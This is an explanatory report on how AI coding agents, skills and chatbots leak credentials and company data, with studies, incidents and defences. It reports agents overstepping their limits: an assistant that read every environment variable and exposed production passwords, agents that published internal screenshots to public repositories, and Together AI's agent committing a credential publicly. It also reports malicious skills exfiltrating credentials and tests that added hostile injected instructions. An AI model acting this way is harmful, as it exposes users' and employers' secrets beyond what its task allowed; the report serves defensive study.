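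The table applies each of GitGuardian's yearly rates, read as secrets per hundred commits, to 1,000 commits. It assumes that every secret worked when the developer committed it, which overstates the danger but keeps the comparison simple.

| Per 1,000 commits | All public commits | Claude Code commits |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets committed | 15 | 32 |
| Secrets published after a scan that finds 90% | 1 or 2 | 3 |
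| Secrets published after a scan that finds 37% | 9 or 10 | 20 |
| Still working three to four years later, with no scan | About 10 | About 20 |
| Still working a day later, if all expire after an hour | 0 | 0 |

At the December rate, both columns would start at about 13.

The two scanning rates come from tests of the same program, TruffleHog. In *IssueGuard* (2026), it found over 90% of the secrets in GitHub issue reports, where users describe bugs. In *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), it found only 36.6% of those in live web applications. Neither test used ordinary commits, so the table gives a plausible range, not a forecast. Detection also depends on the surrounding text. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) reports that TruffleHog missed AWS keys that stood alone but found all of them when the matching secret key was present.

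A scan that finds 90% of secrets would reduce the figure in the right-hand column from 32 to 3, while eliminating the gap between Claude Code and everyone else would reduce it only to 15. However, about half of TruffleHog's alerts in the *IssueGuard* test were false. At that rate, catching 29 secrets among the Claude Code commits would also produce roughly 29 false alarms, and developers who see enough of those may start to ignore the scanner.

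The scan has to run before the push, the step that uploads commits to GitHub. GitHub's own push protection has been on by default for public repositories since February 2024, so the secrets in GitGuardian's count for 2025 are those that push protection did not recognise or that developers pushed anyway. A scanner on the developer's machine can look for other kinds of secrets. If the repository has GitHub's Secret Protection product, coding agents can also request a scan through GitHub's MCP server, a feature that entered preview in March 2026 and became generally available in May. A scan that git starts automatically at every commit is more dependable, because neither the agent nor the developer has to remember it. Scanning code cannot catch secrets that leak without a commit, and GitGuardian found that 28% of incidents among its customers began entirely outside repositories, in tools such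 as Slack.

A token that expires after an hour limits the damage when a scan misses a leak, even if the token's owner never learns of it. Developers also have less reason to paste such a token into a file, since the program would stop working once the token expired.

An hour is still long enough for an attack. Truffle Security published AWS test keys that raise an alarm when anyone tries them, and those on GitHub were tried 43 times within the first hour. The experiment used only one repository on each platform, and some attempts may have come from researchers. Truffle Security estimates that automated scanners find a new key in about five minutes. Automatic revocation can be faster. In a demonstration, a program detected and revoked a GitHub token 12 seconds after the push.

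Many services don't yet offer short-lived credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% needed credentials. Static keys or personal access tokens were used by 53%, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard way to issue tokens with limited permissions and an expiry date. Even where short-lived tokens are available, a program has to prove its identity to get a new one. If it does so with a permanent password in a .env file, an attacker who steals that password can use it to request new tokens.

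## Credentials an agent reads while doing its task

An agent can expose a password without committing any code. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), a November article on the technology site TechRadar, describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the environment variables on the computer. This exposed live production passwords and tokens for HR systems. The assistant also read entire configuration files repeatedly over ten sessions.

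TechRadar tagged the article with NordLayer, a network security company, and its product AI Scout, which suggests that the case came from a vendor. In the headline and summary, Udinmwen describes a leak but names no outsider who received the passwords. The first recipient was presumably the company running the model. According to the headline, the assistant also confessed, but a model can generate an apology whether or not anything leaked, so the session transcript would be better evidence.

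The assistant probably needed only one or two settings, and listing every variable is a quick way to find them. Programmers do this too, but their list appears on one person's screen, while an agent's list goes into the context and the transcript.

Agents have improvised in a similar way when a tool lacked a feature. *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) describes developers who asked their agents for before-and-after pictures of a change. GitHub's command-line program could not attach images to a pull request, so the agents created public repositories, put the screenshots there and linked to them. Researchers at the security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations, including customer billing records. In 93% of cases the repository belonged to an employee's personal account, which a scan of the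 company's own repositories would miss.

### Why the permission rules allowed it

Docker, a company whose software isolates programs from the rest of a computer, points out that a coding agent runs with the user's own file permissions and credentials. The agent can therefore list any variable that the user can list, so the operating system did not block the assistant's request.

Security advice tells developers to put secrets in environment variables. NVIDIA explains that the usual purpose is to avoid writing them to disk. This protects against someone who finds a stray file, but an agent can print all the variables with one short command. Referring to a password by its variable name keeps it out of Claude Code's saved approvals, but does not help if the agent prints the variable.

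The security company Knostic found that Claude Code loaded .env files without asking, though current versions may not. Loading a password into a program's memory does not put it in the model's context, but Knostic warns that even a seemingly harmless command could then print the password.

Human approval is a weak safeguard here because a request to list the settings looks like ordinary troubleshooting. Claude Code's auto mode is supposed to block commands that print live credentials, but its classifier checks each command before it runs and may have no information about what the variables contain.

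Telling the agent not to expose credentials again may not help either. Udinmwen's summary attributes the repeated exposure to agents' lack of institutional memory. A correction made in one session carries over to the next only if someone saves it in the agent's instructions, and even then the model may not follow it.

A more dependable control is to start the agent with only the variables its task needs. In the November case, this would have kept unrelated passwords out of the list, though the configuration files would still have needed deny rules. A typical machine may hold several secrets, as GitGuardian found 33,185 unique secrets on the 6,943 machines infected in the Shai-Hulud 2 campaign, or nearly five per machine. Of those machines, 59% were running CI jobs, so cleaning up developers' laptops would not be enough.

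### Where a secret goes from the context

The agent resends the earlier part of the session to the model in each round of its loop. If it reads a password and then works for another forty rounds, it may send the password to the provider forty more times, unless the program shortens the context. The agent can also copy the password into a test or configuration file, and the password may then end up in a commit.

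The password may also re-enter the context later from the copy on the developer's machine. OffSeq's *Every AI coding agent writes the secrets you paste* reproduces a Reddit post that describes agents reusing their history files as context, though such a post is weak evidence of how common this is.

A provider may also train models on the session if its terms and the user's settings allow it. Models have reproduced credentials from their training data, and *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recovered some from commercial systems using only the models' output.

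In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, HD Moore (2026), chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, investigated what happens to secrets at the companies that process prompts. Between July and November 2026, a Dragos team sent popular AI services nearly two million prompts containing planted secrets. According to Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, each secret went to one provider in one prompt. The secrets included keys to empty AWS accounts, server passwords and unique web addresses. If anyone used one, Moore could tell which provider's copy had leaked.

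Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and these contained about two hundred AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to add users of their own.

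Some of the requests stolen from the other two providers were marked for zero data retention, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a digest by the site anoni.net. The setting limits what a provider routinely stores after answering, but an intruder can copy a prompt while the provider is processing it.

Developers may not know which company processes their prompts. OpenRouter, for example, passes requests to many companies that run models, and a request may go through more than one intermediary, each of which can read all of it. After Moore's findings, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the entry points that providers offer for particular models. Some of the withdrawals were precautionary, and the research found no breach of OpenRouter itself.

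Some exposure happened without a break-in. Moore found a marketplace where the cheapest seller handled each request and could log the prompts. Some sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections who tried the planted passwords. The Chinese AI company MiniMax acknowledged that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some requests and opened some of them, including addresses from requests marked for zero retention. It found no other disclosure of prompts to third parties, but a private web address can itself contain a token that grants access.

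Dragos sells security products, but its evidence is unusually direct because it used each secret only once. The method detects a secret only when someone tries to use it, so it misses thieves who store a key for later. Calculating a leak rate for any one provider would also require knowing how many of the two million prompts that provider received.

One of the leaks began with a coding agent's mistake. Together AI, which runs models for other companies, had kept samples of customers' prompts from June and July in a private repository for testing. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's coding agent committed a credential for that repository to a public GitHub repository. An outsider downloaded the samples, which included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. According to TrustList's *Together AI says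 a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*, the outsider then tested secrets found in the samples.

A scan before the push might have stopped Together AI's agent from publishing the credential. Removing secrets from the samples before storing them would have protected customers even if the repository leaked. Neither measure would have been enough at another provider, NEAR AI. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that logs had exposed two customers' API keys and that an intruder could have watched requests as a server processed them, including those in NEAR AI's confidential mode.

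Customers can't check most of this themselves, so they should rotate any live credential that has entered a prompt sent to an affected provider. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, gave its users that advice. Moore also recommends that companies plant decoy credentials in their own prompts and treat any use of one as an incident. A company can avoid outside providers by running a model on its own hardware, but the cheapest complete machine he lists costs $6,950, and he thinks this is worthwhile for most teams only when the work is their most sensitive.

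### Credentials leaked by agent skills

Agents also run code written by strangers. An agent skill is a package of instructions for the model, often with scripts to carry them out. In many agents, an installed skill has the same access as the agent, including access to environment variables and .env files.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, measured how often skills expose credentials. In February 2026 they recorded all 170,226 skills on the SkillsMP marketplace and drew a random sample of 17,022. Keyword searches and automated analysis of the text and code narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates. The researchers ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated container containing fake credentials, three times under ordinary conditions and three times with hostile instructions in the content that the skill read. Three reviewers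 then examined the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously.

The reviewers confirmed that 520 skills leaked credentials, through 1,708 issues. They judged 83 malicious and the other 437 careless. The 520 make up 3.1% of the sample, which suggests about 5,200 leaking skills in the whole marketplace. The true number could be higher, because the keyword search eliminated nearly half the sample before any skill ran. The study gives a popular skill the same weight as one that nobody installs, so 3.1% doesn't measure a user's chance of installing a leaking skill.

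Leftover debugging code accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the careless skills. Programmers often print a value to check it while testing a script, and if they leave that line in, the value enters the agent's context when the agent runs the script. One skill for Google's office software printed the user's access token and the refresh token used to obtain new ones.

Chen and colleagues classified 397 of the 520 cases (76.3%) as detectable only by reading the skill's description and code together. One malicious skill offered weather forecasts, while its code read the user's credentials and sent them to an outside address. Its description looks harmless, and its code could belong to a legitimate tool that needs to send credentials to a service. A reader has to see both to notice that a weather skill doesn't need the user's credentials.

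The figure also reflects the researchers' definition of a leak as exposure that the skill's stated purpose neither declares nor requires. To apply it, a reviewer usually has to know that purpose. But 352 skills leaked credentials through printed or logged output, and at least 229 of them must be among the 397. A simple check for code that prints tokens could flag many of these without using the skill's description, although it would also flag some harmless code.

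The researchers also report that 466 of the 520 skills leaked during normal execution. But by their own classification, 237 skills leaked consistently only after the researchers added hostile instructions, so at most 283 (54%) leaked reliably in ordinary use.

Of the 520 skills, 107 had credentials written directly into their files, and about half of those also leaked credentials when they ran. Commit messages for 72% of the 107 showed signs of AI-assisted development. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that coding assistants spread insecure habits. To support that, they would need to compare the 72% with the share among skills without such credentials, which could be just as high in a marketplace for AI tools.

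After the researchers reported their findings, SkillsMP removed all the malicious skills and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with hardcoded credentials. The same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories, so the owners still had to revoke them.

Skill authors can prevent the most common leak by deleting the print statements. As a second layer of protection, the program that runs the agent could search the output for the exact values of any credentials it supplied and replace them before the model receives the output. This would be more reliable than guessing which strings look like passwords, but it would miss a value that a script had encoded or split up.

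### Keeping the value out of the context

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* describes a design in which the agent never receives the credential. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* comes from researchers at Corvic AI, who tested their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault. A request works as follows:

1. The company stores a credential in the vault as part of a named connector, together with the address of the service that accepts it.
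2. The agent's code receives the connector's name but not the credential.
3. The agent sends a request to the service through that connector.
4. A separate component adds the credential if the request is going to the stored address.
5. The service's response returns to the agent.

The researchers ran two experiments in September 2026 with code inside the product's sandbox, one using a connector for GitHub and the other a connector for FRED, an economic data service. They searched for the credentials in environment variables, in 12 common file locations and in the requests as the agent's code prepared them. They also sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, to see whether the vault would attach the credential to a request to the wrong recipient.

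All 16 security checks passed. The GitHub request succeeded although the code that made it contained no credential, which shows the vault had supplied one. Without that success, the other checks would have meant little, since a sandbox with no credentials or network access would also pass them. While the GitHub connector was active, OpenAI's service rejected a request because the request carried no login, so the vault had not sent the GitHub credential there.

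The FRED connector failed because the vault put the key in the request's header, while FRED expects it in the web address. The key stayed secret, but the failure shows that the design depends on someone configuring each service correctly. The experiments did not measure price or delay. A vault also gathers many credentials in one place, which makes it an attractive target. In 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to stored secrets and told affected users to replace them.

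The researchers acknowledge that they did not test what happens when a service redirects a request, or verify how the vault encrypts stored credentials. They also did not test a model against a standard set of prompt injection attacks, which they consider the most valuable next step.

The vault would have helped in the November case if the production passwords had been stored there instead of in environment variables, but it would not necessarily help an agent repair a failing database test. Corvic's vault adds credentials to web requests, whereas database programs commonly connect in other ways and need the password themselves. More than a third of the secrets that Apiiro found in current Claude Code settings files gave direct access to databases, so this gap is considerable. For a test database, the simpler solution is a password that gives access to nothing valuable.

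### What the agent can still do with the access

An agent that cannot read a key can still use it. If the GitHub connector has permission to delete repositories, the agent can delete one by mistake or because of an injected instruction, and the vault will supply the credential as usual. The Corvic researchers scored eight threats with and without the vault by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The scores are their judgements of their own product, but they show where the researchers expect it to help least.

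| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Credential found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| Stolen long-lived token reused | 20 | 8 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |

The low score for pasted secrets depends on people using the connectors, because the vault cannot stop someone from typing a key into a prompt. The researchers therefore also recommend software that detects and blocks pasted credentials.

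Restricting what each connector can do reduces the other risks. The researchers recommend separate accounts for reading and writing, and conventional software that checks the destination and type of every request. They also recommend requiring human approval for deletions, publication and bulk exports. NVIDIA further recommends blocking an agent's network access by default, allowing only the addresses its tasks require, and giving the agent no access to the controls that enforce this.

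The vault also doesn't keep the data out of the context. If an agent uses a connector to look up a customer, the password stays in the vault, but the customer's name and address come back in the response and go to the model provider with the next request.

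## Samsung and CISA: staff who put restricted material into ChatGPT

A vault can keep a password from a model provider, but a person usually has to decide whether the provider may receive a contract, a customer record or a page of source code. Samsung employees got this wrong in 2023, and according to anonymous officials, the acting head of the US government's cybersecurity agency did too in 2025.

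### Samsung's three leaks

Samsung Electronics blocked ChatGPT at work until 11 March 2023, when its chip division opened it to staff so that they could keep up with the technology. Jeong (2023), in *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT*, reported three leaks in less than 20 days:

- An engineer found an error in a program that downloads equipment measurements from a database, pasted in all the source code and asked for a fix.
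- Another pasted in the code of a program that identifies defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to optimise it.
- A third employee used an app from the Korean internet company Naver to turn a phone recording of a meeting into text, then asked ChatGPT to write the minutes.

Naver may have received the recording too, but Jeong counts only what went into ChatGPT. At the time, OpenAI could use ChatGPT conversations for training, and Samsung warned staff that it could not retrieve the data. Jeong does not report that anyone outside OpenAI saw the data.

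As an emergency measure, Samsung limited each question to 1,024 bytes, or roughly 170 words of English. This would stop someone from pasting in a whole program or meeting transcript at once, but an employee could still paste a password, which needs only a few bytes, or a file in pieces.

Samsung banned ChatGPT and other AI tools on 28 April, but only in the division that makes phones and home appliances, according to Kim (2023), in *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*. The chip division, where the reported leaks happened, only curtailed its use of them. The memo announcing the ban also forbade staff to enter company information into AI tools outside work. Employees who broke the rules risked dismissal, according to Gordon (2023), in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*. Samsung called the ban temporary and promised its own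 tools for translating and summarising documents.

The details of the three leaks come from Jeong's report, which Samsung declined to confirm. The company did confirm the ban in May and gave "misuse" as the reason, according to Channels TV (2023).

Samsung has since reversed the policy. Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday* reports that the phone and appliance division opened all three services to its staff in June 2026, after a pilot with about 2,500 employees. The chip division already used Claude and added ChatGPT the same day, according to TechBriefly (2026). Later that month, OpenAI announced in *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) that ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex would be available to every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea and to the phone and appliance division worldwide.

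### The uploads at CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), defends US civilian government networks. In January 2026 the news site Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only", which restricts public release.

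DHS blocked ChatGPT for most employees at the time, but Gottumukkala had an exception. Much of the rest of the account comes from unnamed officials, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026).

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT | CISA, on the record |
| He asked for it himself soon after arriving in May 2025 | Three anonymous officials |
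| He uploaded documents marked "for official use only", which set off alerts and a DHS review | Four anonymous officials |
| Several alerts came in the first week of August alone | One anonymous official |
| He last used ChatGPT in mid-July | CISA, on the record |

CISA's spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, said that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". Hansen, a reporter for the government technology site MeriTalk, notes that the agency's dates conflict with Politico's. If Gottumukkala stopped in mid-July, new uploads can't explain alerts in August. In her published remarks, McCarthy did not say whether he uploaded the documents or what the controls were.

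The outcome of the review remained unclear when the story broke. Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala in February to ask for the review's findings and a list of the documents. He also asked what the exception had covered and whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files. Later that month DHS moved Gottumukkala to a post at its headquarters. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) describes wider doubts about his leadership, so the move is weak evidence of how DHS judged the uploads.

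If the officials' account is right, the alerts detected the upload but did not prevent it. DLP software that blocked documents with this marking would have stopped the upload. DHS also had an internal chatbot, DHSChat, which keeps users' input within federal networks.

### Four ways to misjudge

A person who sends restricted material to an AI service may have made any of four mistakes, and each needs a different remedy:

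- not knowing how sensitive the data is
- knowing how sensitive it is but misjudging what the tool does with it
- assuming that a personal account has the same terms as a company account
- treating permission to use a tool as permission to put any data into it

The two Samsung engineers probably knew that the code was internal. They more likely misjudged the tool, treating ChatGPT like a program on their own computer rather than a service run by another company. Their division's recent decision to allow ChatGPT may also have contributed. The notice that came with it, as Jeong reports it, told staff to be careful about internal information but did not mention source code.

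The employee with the meeting recording may not have known how sensitive it was. Source code looks like company property, but a recording's sensitivity depends on what people said, and nobody had marked this one as sensitive.

The CISA documents had their level printed on them, so Gottumukkala is unlikely to have been unaware of it. The officials' account best fits the last mistake, because he had permission to use the tool but the documents had their own restrictions. He may instead have misjudged the tool, thinking that the "DHS controls" made the upload safe. The exception may also have covered such documents. Its text would settle this, so Grassley's question about its scope is the most useful one in the letter.

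Neither case clearly shows anyone confusing the terms of two accounts. For coding assistants, however, this is an easy mistake to make.

### The same assistant under different terms

A developer can use the coding assistants Claude Code and GitHub Copilot through a personal subscription or an employer's account. Each program works in much the same way with either, but the terms depend on the account.

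| Account | Does the provider train on the sessions? | A detail that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes, if the user's setting allows it | Sessions flagged for safety review may train safety models in any case |
| Claude Team, Enterprise and API | No, unless the customer opts in | Saved chats and coding sessions can stay in the product |
| Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Yes, unless the user opts out | Opting out stops only later collection |
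| Copilot Business and Enterprise | No | A developer's personal plan does not come under the company's agreement |

The training setting also affects how long the provider keeps the data. If a developer fixes the failing database test through a personal Pro account with training switched on, Anthropic may keep the company's code for five years, instead of the standard 30 days for a Team account. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes the exception for flagged sessions.

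GitHub began training on individual users' Copilot sessions on 24 April 2026. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) says that it does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the code as stored. But when a developer uses Copilot in a private repository, GitHub may train on the prompts, suggestions and surrounding code, which count as interaction data. GitHub may also share this data with its parent company, Microsoft, but not with outside model providers. GitHub's announcements set no retention period for any plan.

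Some company code is exempt from training even when the developer uses a personal plan. GitHub excludes repositories that belong to enterprises and, according to Roboin Blog (2026), users whose accounts belong to a paying organisation. But the employer still doesn't control the account and can't see what went through it.

A rule that says only "Copilot is approved" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify the licence or the training setting. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* approves Copilot for the university's code only through licences that the university manages. Staff may use a personal plan only if they switch training off and get written approval first.

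Many employees use personal accounts for work. BriefGlance's *The Invisible AI Workforce* (2026) summarises Harmonic Security's analysis of nearly two million minutes of AI sessions. Harmonic sells software for monitoring AI use. It found that 64.5% of personal account use was for work, and that employees hardly distinguished between personal and company accounts. They may not know that the terms differ, though some may know and prefer the account they already have.

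### How many employees share company data

The best independent evidence is a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, run from November 2024 to January 2025 according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) found that 48% of employees had uploaded company information to a public AI tool, 14% rarely and 34% at least sometimes. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped fund the study, but the university team conducted it independently.

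The summary describes the uploads behind the 48% figure as "sensitive company information", but the survey item was worded only as "company information", with financial, sales and customer information as examples. A sales brochure and a customer database could both count. The figure also seems to exclude employees who don't use AI. Melbourne Business School describes the equivalent group in the Australian results as employees who use AI, and the share of all employees would be lower.

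The survey also found that 56% of the employees had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to, and only 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Surveys that ask about violations will miss some, because people who don't know the rules can't report breaking them.

Other surveys produced different figures because their questions differed. In a poll of 6,500 people in seven countries, 43% said they shared sensitive work information with AI tools, according to ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools*. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as sensitive. Okta, which sells login and access software, asked about particular kinds of data for its *AI Agents at Work 2026* and found that 29% had shared confidential company documents and 16% had shared passwords or other logins. Its question covered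 all AI tools, including those approved by employers, so some of the document sharing was permitted, but sharing a live password is harder to justify with any tool.

### Why shares of "sensitive" prompts differ

Software that monitors what employees send avoids the problem of self-reporting. The largest such analysis published in 2026 is Harmonic Security's *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025*. It covers 22,458,240 prompts and file uploads by employees of Harmonic's customers in the US and the UK, and found 579,113 instances of sensitive data, or 2.6%.

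Source code and related technical material made up 30% of these instances. Credentials made up only 1% (5,903 instances), but in coding tools they made up nearly 13% of the sensitive data.

Harmonic has published very different figures at other times. In January 2025 it found that about one prompt in ten could expose sensitive data, according to THE Journal's *1 in 10 AI Prompts Could Expose Sensitive Data* (2025). For the second quarter of that year it gave separate figures for prompts and files, according to Axios' *Workers are spilling secrets to chatbots* (2025). Harmonic updated the figure for files in the third quarter. The security company LayerX looked at pasted text instead, and Shadow AI Watch reports its figures second-hand.

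| Analysis | What it counted | Share called sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic, published January 2025 | Prompts | About 10% |
| Harmonic, April to June 2025 | One million prompts | 4.4% |
| Harmonic, April to June 2025 | 20,000 uploaded files | 22% |
| Harmonic, July to September 2025 | Uploaded files | 26.4% |
| Harmonic, all of 2025 | Prompts and uploads together | 2.6% |
| LayerX, 2025 | Text pasted into accounts the employer doesn't manage | At least 21% |

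Much of the spread in these figures comes from differences in the denominator. A file is longer than a typical question and more likely to contain something sensitive. People also tend to paste existing material, such as a contract or an error log, while the typed questions that LayerX's figure excludes may contain no company data at all.

The share of prompts that contain sensitive data also depends on which tools are counted, even if employees behave the same way. Harmonic's total for 2025 includes 4.1 million prompts to translation tools and 2.1 million to design tools, which rarely contained sensitive data. Excluding these prompts would raise the share from 2.6% to about 3.5%.

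Each vendor also decides what "sensitive" means. Harmonic counts source code, legal discussion and financial projections, among other categories. Its software can recognise code but may not detect whether the company has already published it. A classifier that counts all code will flag more prompts as sensitive than one that counts only code from private repositories. Harmonic does not report its classifier's error rate. A change in the classifier or in the mix of customers could also change the percentage from one quarter to the next.

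Harmonic's data come from web browsers, so they would not include prompts to a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Coding tools made up only 0.4% of the prompts, which can't be a fair measure of how much code goes to AI providers. The data also come from companies that care enough about the problem to pay for monitoring.

These percentages are most useful for tracking one company over time, because the same software applies the same definition every month and a change is more likely to reflect a change in what employees do. They don't give the probability that a given employee will cause a leak.

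### Do bans push use out of sight?

Gillespie and her team concluded from their survey that outright bans "may be ineffective". She told HR Grapevine (2025) that when employers prohibit generative AI, "people hide what they're doing". In the survey, 57% of employees had hidden their use of AI or presented its output as their own. But people also hide AI use to take credit for the work, and a survey at one point in time can't show that bans caused the concealment. Some employers may have introduced a ban because their staff were already careless.

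Harmonic argues more forcefully that blocking backfires. Its customers' employees used 665 AI tools, too many for a block list. Harmonic also says people who lose access turn to personal devices and home networks. But it sells an alternative to blocking, and its browser data can't show how much use moves to devices it doesn't monitor.

It also cites MIT research. According to Fortune (2025), that research found that only 40% of companies had bought AI subscriptions, while employees at over 90% of companies used personal tools. Harmonic at one point restates this as over 90% of *employees*, which is a much bigger claim. The MIT study drew on interviews with 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders. It suggests that people bring their own tools when their employer provides none, but it does not measure the effect of a ban.

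The two cases offer some support for blocking ChatGPT. At Samsung, the reported leaks began after the chip division lifted its block, and at CISA, the uploads were made under an exception to the agency's block. Neither case involved someone getting around a working block, although an employer would be less likely to notice if someone did.

A ban can reduce how much data leaves the organization, but it can make the remaining leaks harder to find. Whether a ban is worthwhile depends on the data. Blocking access makes sense for a database of medical records, even if a few people evade the block, but for ordinary unpublished code, hidden use may well be worse than supervised use. A ban also becomes harder to sustain as AI becomes part of the job, as Samsung's reversal suggests.

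### Approved tools and rules that developers can apply

An approved tool with a company account deals with two of the four mistakes, because the employer has checked what the provider does with the data and staff no longer have to compare the terms of different accounts. But the tool has to be good enough that people want to use it. Harmonic found that 16.9% of the sensitive data went through free personal accounts, and it lists low usage limits and missing features in the company's version among the reasons. Some employees don't know that a company version exists.

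When a company approves a tool or grants an exception, it should name the permitted data in the same sentence, because approval alone doesn't establish which data may go into the tool. A provider with good terms can still be breached, and an approved assistant may fail to follow sensitivity labels, as happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot. An exception that read "You may use ChatGPT until September for public documents" would have left Gottumukkala little room for misunderstanding.

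Most developers will not remember a long classification standard while they are fixing a bug. A company could keep its formal levels but give developers a shorter version, written in terms of the things they handle:

| Material | Where it may go |
|---|---|
| Published code, public documentation, made-up test data | Any assistant |
| Unpublished code, error messages without customer data | The company's account only |
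| Customer records, production logs, live credentials, documents marked as restricted | No assistant without specific approval |

Samsung's measurement program would fall in the middle row and CISA's contracting documents in the last row. The employee would still have to use judgement about the meeting recording, but would know that a personal account is not allowed.

A company can test whether the short version helps by giving several developers the same twenty files and asking where each may go. The answers should be compared with the correct ones, since people can agree and all be wrong. Agreement alone also flatters a scheme with few levels. Two people who guess at random will agree on a quarter of the files if there are four equally common answers, and on half if there are two. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

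kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two developers agree on 70% of the files, kappa is 0.6 with four levels but only 0.4 with two. Guesses match more often when there are fewer levels, so a simpler scheme has to produce clearly higher agreement before the company can attribute the increase to anything else.

General training in AI is unlikely to be enough to prevent such leaks. In the Melbourne survey, 63% of employees with AI training reported inappropriate or complacent use, compared with 46% of those without, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. The measure includes habits such as putting less effort into work, so the difference is not evidence that trained employees leak more data. Trained employees may also be more confident, or work in places that adopted AI before setting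 rules for it.

### Warnings at the moment of pasting

A warning that appears when someone pastes text can correct a mistake before the data is sent. It can also be tailored to the mistake, for example by giving an employee on a personal account a link to the company one, or by telling someone with a restricted document that permission to use the tool doesn't cover it. Harmonic describes an organisation whose engineers used fifteen coding tools. The organisation gave them an approved tool and set up alerts for credentials across all the tools, after which "credential exposure dropped to zero". Harmonic gives no numbers or time period, and because the organisation made both changes at once, the alerts may not explain the whole drop.

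The drawback is false alarms. Suppose 26 of every 1,000 prompts are sensitive, as in Harmonic's data for 2025, and the software catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would then issue about 23 correct warnings and 49 false ones. If two in three warnings are wrong, people will soon click through them, much as Claude Code's users approved nearly all of its permission requests.

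Warnings work best where the software can recognise something definite, such as the marking on the CISA documents or a key with a known format. In these cases the software can block the upload and let the user ask for an exception. Samsung's source code would have been harder to catch, because software can identify code more easily than it can determine whose it is or whether it is secret. A warning for any long piece of code would probably have caught both engineers, but it would also interrupt everyone who pastes code legitimately.

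Browser warnings also appear only when a person pastes something. A coding agent opens files by itself, so the check has to run in the agent or on its network connection.

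## Microsoft 365 Copilot and labels that were not enforced

Sensitive data can reach an AI assistant even when people have classified it correctly. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, summarised emails labelled confidential, although the organisations had set up a DLP policy to prevent this. (GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant, is a separate Microsoft-owned product.) In the Samsung and CISA cases, staff sent the material themselves, but here the users had followed the rules and the software failed to apply them.

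### The failure and the repair

The fault affected Copilot Chat, where users ask questions about their own mail and documents. Microsoft tracked it as advisory CW1226324. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft attributed the fault in the advisory to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders seem to have been unaffected.

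The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* has the fullest timeline, and TechInformed (2026) adds a later report on the fix.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Customers first report the problem |
| 3 February | Microsoft issues the advisory and starts to deploy a patch within three hours of logging the fault |
| 10 February | Microsoft says the fix is rolling out |
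| 18 February | Microsoft is contacting some of the affected users |
| 20 February | The fix has reached most of the affected environments |

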